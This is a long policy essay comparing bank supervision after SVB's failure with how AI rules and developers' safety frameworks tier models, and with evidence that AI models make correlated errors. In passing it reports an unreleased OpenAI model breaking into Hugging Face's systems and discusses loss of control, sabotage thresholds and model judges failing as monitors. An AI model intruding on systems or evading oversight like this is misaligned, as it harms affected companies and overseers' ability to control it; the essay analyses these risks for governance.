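Slow supervision explains more of SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the OIG (2023), found that supervisors had not adapted their approach as SVB grew larger and more complicated. According to the Federal Reserve, the OIG's 2011 review of 35 small banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 had found similar delays, with many examiners identifying the main risks but not making the boards act in time. Rosengren and Comati trace the delay to a habit of taking strong action only once a bank has lost money. They argue that supervisors should have stepped in when SVB was taking the risk. That would have meant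 objecting to a profitable bank's government-backed bonds in 2020 or 2021, when interest rates were close to zero.

Banks offered a third explanation. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. He wanted examiners to concentrate on core financial risks and did not think tougher supervision or more rules would be enough. His organisation's members would benefit from fewer findings, but the list of 31 findings gives him some support. Tarullo, who generally favours strict regulation, also supports part of his argument. He thinks supervisors looked almost exclusively at SVB's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had.

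These explanations are fairly compatible. The higher size threshold probably did more damage by delaying close supervision than by lowering SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. SVB bought most of its bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it was still in the lower tier or had just left it. A larger supervisory team would have had time to ask what would happen if interest rates rose, though it might still have missed the danger.

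### Tarullo on what supervision is for

SVB met its capital requirements until it failed, so it is not obvious which standard its supervisors should have enforced. Tarullo points out that regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. They have to set limits on things they can observe, such as capital, and banks can meet those limits while taking more risk than the limits were supposed to allow.

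Tarullo gives the example of credit lines. The first international capital rules required no capital for a bank's promise to lend for up to a year, but did require it for longer promises, so banks offered many credit lines that lasted just under a year. Tarullo thinks the job of supervisors is to find such gaps and restore the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, without quietly raising it. At SVB, they should have asked whether a 12% capital ratio meant anything when the bank could not sell its bonds without wiping out its capital.

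Tarullo doubts that supervisors can do this reliably. Few voters or interest groups want stricter supervision in good times. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Supervision has also become harder as banks have grown. The five largest American bank holding companies had $2.3 trillion in assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024. Tarullo thinks artificial intelligence may eventually be supervisors' best hope of keeping up.

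Tarullo acknowledges that investigators study failed banks and rarely hear about the ones that supervisors saved. Broader studies suggest that supervision generally makes banks safer. But three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within two months, a poor result for a system regulators had rebuilt after 2008.

### Fewer findings and higher thresholds

The Federal Reserve's current reforms follow the distraction theory. In operating principles published in late October 2025, the Fed told supervisors to find material financial risks and make banks fix them early, according to the BIS. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that "more findings do not equal better supervision". In September 2026 she announced the initial findings of an independent review, which reached a compatible conclusion: supervisors had known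 SVB was vulnerable and had failed to act (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The review's first instalment mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it provides little independent confirmation.

There is a good case for the new focus. A bank with 31 open findings can make progress on 25 of them and still fail because of the other six. A shorter list would make it harder for managers and supervisors to avoid the most important problem.

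But supervisors have to recognise a risk as material before they can focus on it. At SVB they did not recognise interest-rate risk until late 2022, after most of the damage was done. Weak governance can also be an early sign of financial trouble, as it was at HBOS. FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2026) reports Bowman as saying that the new approach does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk. But supervisors may have little time for nonfinancial risk, because the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

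In November 2025 the Federal Reserve made it easier for large banks to count as "well managed". Banks without that status face restrictions on acquisitions and some new business. The Fed rates large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and previously a deficient rating on any of the three meant a bank was not well managed. A bank can now keep the status with one rating of Deficient-1, the milder of the two failing grades. The change stops a single weakness, such as poor record-keeping, from holding back a bank with plenty of capital and cash. But Silicon Valley Bank would also have counted as well managed under the new rule in August 2022, seven months before it failed, because it had satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity and a single Deficient-1, for governance.

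The size thresholds are also going up again. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions and let banks grow larger before tougher standards applied. Some adjustment is sensible, because inflation and economic growth push banks over a fixed dollar threshold without making them riskier. But a higher threshold would also let a fast-growing bank get bigger before anyone examined it closely. Regulators could reduce that danger by moving a bank into a stricter tier early if it grew very fast or relied heavily on uninsured deposits.

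In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed new capital rules that Tarullo considers much friendlier to banks than an abandoned 2023 plan. But the proposal would not loosen every rule. It would also change the option that let SVB leave unrealised bond losses out of its capital.

### Designating firms outside banking

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has reversed its policy more than once on when to place nonbank firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It released GE Capital in 2016, after the company sold most of its lending businesses, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential Financial in 2018. A court had already cancelled MetLife's designation, so no designated firms remained. In 2019 the council said it would first try to deal with risky activities across an industry. It would designate a single firm only as a last resort, after weighing the costs and benefits and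 assessing how likely the firm was to get into serious trouble.

The council dropped those conditions in 2023. In 2026 it proposed partly restoring them, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper that argues for bank-style safeguards for AI developers. Mehta takes the reversals as evidence that even an established system of designation depends on who is in power.

The 2019 approach has a stronger case than its critics sometimes allow. If many firms share a dangerous practice, such as promising investors instant withdrawals from assets that are hard to sell, designating one of them leaves the others free to continue. Designation is also expensive for the firm, so it is fair to ask the council to show that the benefits are worth the cost.

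But other agencies may refuse the council's recommendations to restrict an activity. Requiring the council to estimate a firm's chance of distress would also bring back the least reliable part of the old risk scores. AIG had an excellent credit rating in 2006, and officials who had to show that it was likely to fail would almost certainly have left it alone.

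## 2021 to 2026: how AI rules sort models, uses and developers

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. Legislators later added duties for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws whose strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as its models. Developers also test their own models and sort them by what they can do. One model can therefore be in a strict tier under one scheme and not covered by another.

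### Classes of use in the EU

The AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by its intended purpose:

| Class | Examples | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use the system in the EU | Since February 2025, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, assessing credit, safety parts of medical devices | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, 2 August 2028 for products covered by safety law |
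| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Since August 2026, with four more months for some older systems |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Almost none | |

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates when the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new dates can generally keep selling it without meeting those duties, as long as it does not change the design significantly.

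The same amendments banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software firm, sets out in order the tests a company must work through to classify an AI system. The company first checks whether the use is banned. It then checks whether the system belongs to a product that already needs outside safety approval, and whether its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system whose purpose is on the list may still qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3).

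The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of four conditions. According to *EU AI Act Part 3* (2026), a guide from the AI software company Airia, the system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. For example, software that puts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, but software that predicts which applicants will perform best would not.

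The system's provider, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, decides whether the exemption applies, whereas under ARROW the FSA itself placed firms in impact bands. The provider must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and authorities can ask to see them. It must also enter the system in an EU database. The Commission had wanted to delete this registration duty. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the duty's survival but complained that legislators had weakened it. The database matters a good deal because authorities cannot easily check a provider's claim to the exemption if they don't know about it.

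### General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP

A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot know everything its customers will do with it, so classifying the model by use does not work well. The Act therefore gives all providers of such models basic duties, including technical documentation and a policy on copyright, and adds heavier duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

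Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training computation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

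The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. It can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law is concerned with. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

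The presumption applies to a model automatically, and the provider has to argue for an exception, whereas the Financial Stability Oversight Council had to make a case for every nonbank firm it designated.

Providers in the stricter tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

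The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their obligations. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define risk tiers for their models, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office before release. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the 2026 amendments, providers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but signing it creates no legal presumption that they comply.

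### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that the whole financial system stops working because many firms share an exposure or one firm's failure spreads. The AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

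If a terrorist group used one frontier model to make a biological weapon, that would be a systemic risk under the Act, even if every other AI system was working normally. If hundreds of clinics used the same small, specialised model and a faulty update made it misread their scans on the same day, that would be much closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk. But the model would not be in the Act's systemic-risk tier, because it is neither general-purpose nor among the most capable.

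The banking and AI meanings of "systemic risk" overlap when a fault in a frontier model passes into many products. But the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The four do not include the risk of many products failing together, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

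The tier's duties require each provider to assess its own models, which is closer to the microprudential view. People who know the term from banking could easily assume that the tier works like the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks shared by many banks.

### Three American states

California passed the first of the three state laws, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble it closely.

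| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue that makes its developer "large" | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
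| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California requires all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

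New York's law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A firm that sold AI software to every hospital in the state would have no duties under the law if another developer had trained the model.

New York's legislators had first passed a stricter version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment narrowed the group of large developers by adding the revenue test, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on fines.

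Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a compliance audit, so the auditor will largely check whether a company has followed a framework it wrote itself. That check is useful, but a company could pass it by following a weak framework.

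These laws are mostly regulation rather than supervision. They require developers to publish documents and report accidents, but do not give officials continuing access to a company or a broad power to make it change course. Even so, New York has chosen an agency with experience of supervision to administer its law, the RAISE Act. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* reports that the work will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank in 2023. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to each state's emergency-management agency.

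### Levels that developers set for themselves

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework for sorting models by tested capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and legislators drew on them for the EU and American laws.

The basic method is to name a dangerous ability, test whether a model has it, and add safeguards if it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have reduced the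 risk enough, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI starts with what a model can do, allows for its safeguards, and judges how likely severe harm still is. This is a little like ARROW's net probability, the risk left after allowing for a bank's controls. But OpenAI's own leaders make this judgement, whereas FSA officials made it for banks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's top level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly that month, as GPT-6 Astra, after adding safeguards, so reaching the Critical level does not rule out release.

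The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company's framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so testing that model just before release would have been too late.

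Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets where a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that it is safe before launching it. If the model could speed up AI research, the company also does this review before using it widely internally. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

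Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Screen requests with separate AI programs, control access, pay people to find ways round the safeguards, and protect the model from theft |
| The model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise governments on detecting such threats |
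| People rely on the model so heavily that it could plausibly sabotage important work | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| The model could replace Anthropic's researchers, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, and get outside reviews |

The last threshold is hard to measure. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. If models would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, counting both extra computation and better methods, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 in a year to meet the threshold. The policy also requires that AI's own contribution could plausibly explain much of the increase.

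On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had fallen short.

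Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence arrives late, and the PRA tried to do this with banks after 2013. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

Crossing the line does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. GovAI thought, on balance, that being honest about this was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice.

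Anthropic can still pause releases whenever it sees fit. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company said on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

### One model under four schemes

These schemes can classify the same model very differently. Suppose the developer of the invented model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP has revenue of $300 million a year, and a customer uses the model to rank job applicants. Suppose also that tests show the model could give someone with a basic science degree significant help in making a known biological weapon.

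| Scheme | Deciding fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU classes of use | The customer ranks job applicants | High-risk from December 2027 |
| EU tier for general-purpose models | Training used more than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Training used less than 10^26 FLOP | No duties |
| Developers' own frameworks | The model could help make a known weapon | High at OpenAI, and over Anthropic's first threshold |

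If the customer used the model to draft job advertisements instead, that use would not be high-risk, but the other three results would be the same. If the developer trained the model on four times as much text, training would take 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP and the state laws would apply. The developer would have to publish a report on the model, but not a safety framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. It also would not need an audit in Illinois.

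The last row applies only if the developer has a framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Without one, the three state laws impose no duty in response to the weapons result, but the EU would still require the developer to reduce the risk.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Unfair hiring and biological weapons are different problems, so laws about them need not use the same tiers. The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's, which is harder to defend because both are mainly meant to address severe harm from very capable models.

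### The case for tiers

If every AI product had the same duties, a company selling a spam filter might have to pay to test whether the filter could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Anthropic would be in the strict tier, so it is not just asking for lighter treatment for itself. The EU's 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler form of quality management that was previously reserved for the smallest firms.

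Tiers also keep experts from wasting time on thousands of customer-service chatbots. Few people can judge whether a model would help design a pathogen, or whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. METR had extensive private data for its review of Anthropic and still could not settle the second question.

The authorities are fairly small. In May 2024 the Commission said its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. The 2026 amendments gave the office more to supervise, including many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. They also called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

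The AI Office's 140 people may be enough for the top tier. About twelve frontier developers have published frameworks, and if those are the only ones, the office has almost twelve people for each, compared with the FSA's team of eight for HSBC. The real number is lower because many of the staff do other work. But a regulator could get to know a dozen companies well, which the FSA could never have done with 25,000.

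## 2022 to 2026: evidence that AI systems fail together

Even a regulator that knew a dozen frontier developers well could miss a weakness they all shared, as bank supervisors missed the exposures that their banks had in common. AI systems could fail together in at least three ways:

- Many products may run on the same model, so a fault in the model affects all of them.
- Different developers' models may make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.
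- Developers and their customers may rely on the same suppliers of computing, data or software.

Researchers have most closely studied whether different models make similar mistakes, because they can give many models the same questions and compare the answers. There is much less evidence on how many products depend on each model or supplier, because companies rarely have to disclose it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

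If every farmer in a region plants the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The paper quoted an earlier comparison between this kind of farming and lenders' credit assessment methods, which had become more alike before the financial crisis and then failed when the economy changed.

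Their own result was that monoculture can do harm even without a crisis. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which ranks them more accurately than either firm does. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm often gets its own first choice, who may be someone the other firm underrated.

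Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, each of two firms can do better by using a shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better on average if neither used it. This happens when the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the firms. If it made almost no mistakes, both firms would be better off using it.

Companies can also share only part of a system, such as its training data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured whether this makes the companies' systems fail the same people. Suppose three lenders' models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If the errors are unrelated, 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the true figure is 2%, these shared failures are 20 times as common as they would be with unrelated errors. In the experiments, sharing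 training data reliably raised this ratio.

Experiments on sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed results. Systems made by light adaptation, which leaves the model itself unchanged, failed more alike than systems made by retraining it. Many of today's products send instructions to a frontier model without changing it, which seems closer to light adaptation. But the experiments used much smaller and older models, so they are weak evidence about those products.

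Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market with 20 language models. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them were probably poor candidates.

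The simulation also showed a benefit of monoculture. When each employer had one vacancy and applicants could choose among offers, people got jobs they liked better, on average, if every employer used the same model. The top-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that some people will lose every opportunity. That doubt is somewhat persuasive in a job market, where a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but much less so if a fault stops the software of every hospital in a region, because nobody gains from that.

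### Different models with the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs gave the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
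| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% of the time | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% of the time | 33% |

Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The questions may explain part of this. A model with some competence in a subject is more likely to choose a plausible wrong answer than an implausible one, so two models can agree more often than random guessers would without having a common flaw.

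Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for how accurate the models are. Its simplest form is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to each answer. Among 130 models, they found that the more capable ones were more similar, even though they compared each model only with other developers' models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

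Comparing models two at a time can still understate how often all of them fail at once. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time. If their errors are all independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. Now suppose A and B are still independent, but C is wrong when, and only when, A and B are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two models are still independent, but all three are wrong on one question in four.

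*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the best available in mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Chen compares this gap to a known weakness in models for pricing CDOs, the repackaged mortgage securities that cost UBS so much. In those models, a single correlation that fits ordinary losses tends to understate the chance of losses extreme enough to reach the top slice.

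Because the estimate rests on only seventeen problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. The weak models cannot have inflated the figure, though, because a problem counted only if the best models also failed it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an even stronger tendency for models to make the same mistakes. In this 2026 test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't know the answers could not easily have told which model to believe.

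### Checking one model with another

Developers use models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and watch for bad behaviour. This works poorly if the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from a rival model, although the rival had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller model).

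A larger panel helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, showed nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences, and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

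Choosing the second model from a different family makes surprisingly little difference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both accept it = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

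The table shows some values for two equally accurate models.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. By one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But different-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. By another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

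As the table shows, halving each model's error rate reduces joint failures much more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. So even though better models have been found to make more similar mistakes, they may still fail together less often than older models did if they make far fewer mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary questions gives less protection against deliberate attacks, because an attack found on one model often works on others. Mehta warns that this may happen before any single developer's internal review can respond.

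### Ten thousand minimal-risk uses

Different models make similar mistakes to varying degrees, but products that run on the same model share all its faults. Suppose 10,000 small firms in the EU use software for minimal-risk jobs under the AI Act, such as sorting emails, planning delivery rounds and copying details from invoices. Each firm's software stops working on one day in 1,000, and each such day costs the firm €2,000.

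| | Each firm has its own system | All firms use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day, all firms together | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Firms affected on a typical day | About 10 | None |
| Firms affected on the worst day in 1,000 | About 21 | 10,000 |
| Loss on that day | About €42,000 | €20 million |

As with the banks, the individual risks are the same in both columns. The €20 million figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the extra cost to each firm when all of them stop at once. If only one firm has a stoppage, it can hire temporary staff or pass urgent orders to a competitor. If all 10,000 have one on the same day, there will not be enough temporary staff, and the competitors will have the same problem.

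A model that keeps working but starts making mistakes could be harder to detect. If each firm puts 200 invoices a day through the model and an update makes it misread 0.5% of them, each firm gets one misread invoice a day, which looks like ordinary bad luck. Across all the firms, the total is 10,000 a day.

Regulators would have no record of this exposure, because companies do not have to register minimal-risk uses and no authority has the job of adding them up. The closest provision in the AI Act is its market-impact test, which uses a threshold of 10,000 registered business users. But if one software company bought access to the model and sold its product to 10,000 firms, the developer might have only one registered business user. Even an accurate count of users would not measure how much harm they would suffer if the model failed.

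### Shared suppliers

A supplier's failure can stop many organisations at once, even if they use different AI models. This happened outside AI on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals and banks could not use their systems. The outage caused about $5.4 billion in losses, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

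Those computers were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that others relied on. CrowdStrike's share of all computers would therefore have been a poor guide to the harm it could do. Bank supervisors had made a similar mistake by using size as a proxy for impact.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that some global technology companies provide both AI models and the computing power to train and run them. A bank that buys models from two developers as a precaution might find that both run in the same company's data centres. The three largest cloud providers account for 73% of AI infrastructure across financial firms, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*.

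The FSB also surveyed financial authorities and got 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the authorities collected data on how financial firms used AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms' decisions or market movements more alike, the information they would most need to spot a shared exposure. The FSB did find that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and appeared to make little use of it in critical functions.

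In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), Britain's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness common to widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend at the wrong price. Banks made this kind of mistake before 2008 without AI. About half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, so they may struggle to find such a weakness themselves.

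In April 2026 the committee still did not think that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that endangered the whole system, but the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms used more AI (Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By July the Bank was more concerned, mainly because AI progress was increasing the risk from cyberattacks and operational weaknesses (AJ Bell, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, 2026). In August Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor and the FSB's chair, urged financial institutions to make sure that their critical suppliers were resilient (Compliance Alliance, 2026).

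The FSB's main proposals so far are for individual firms. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Two of them cover risks from cyberattacks, information technology and outside suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. These are sensible, but ten banks could each manage their supplier carefully and still all depend on the same supplier.

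Supervisors could share the exposure too. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) warns that authorities that depend on the same AI system as the firms they supervise may notice the resulting weaknesses only after a crisis has begun. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend using several systems from different vendors, trained on different data. Kohli's results suggest that this would help, but less than the number of vendors implies.

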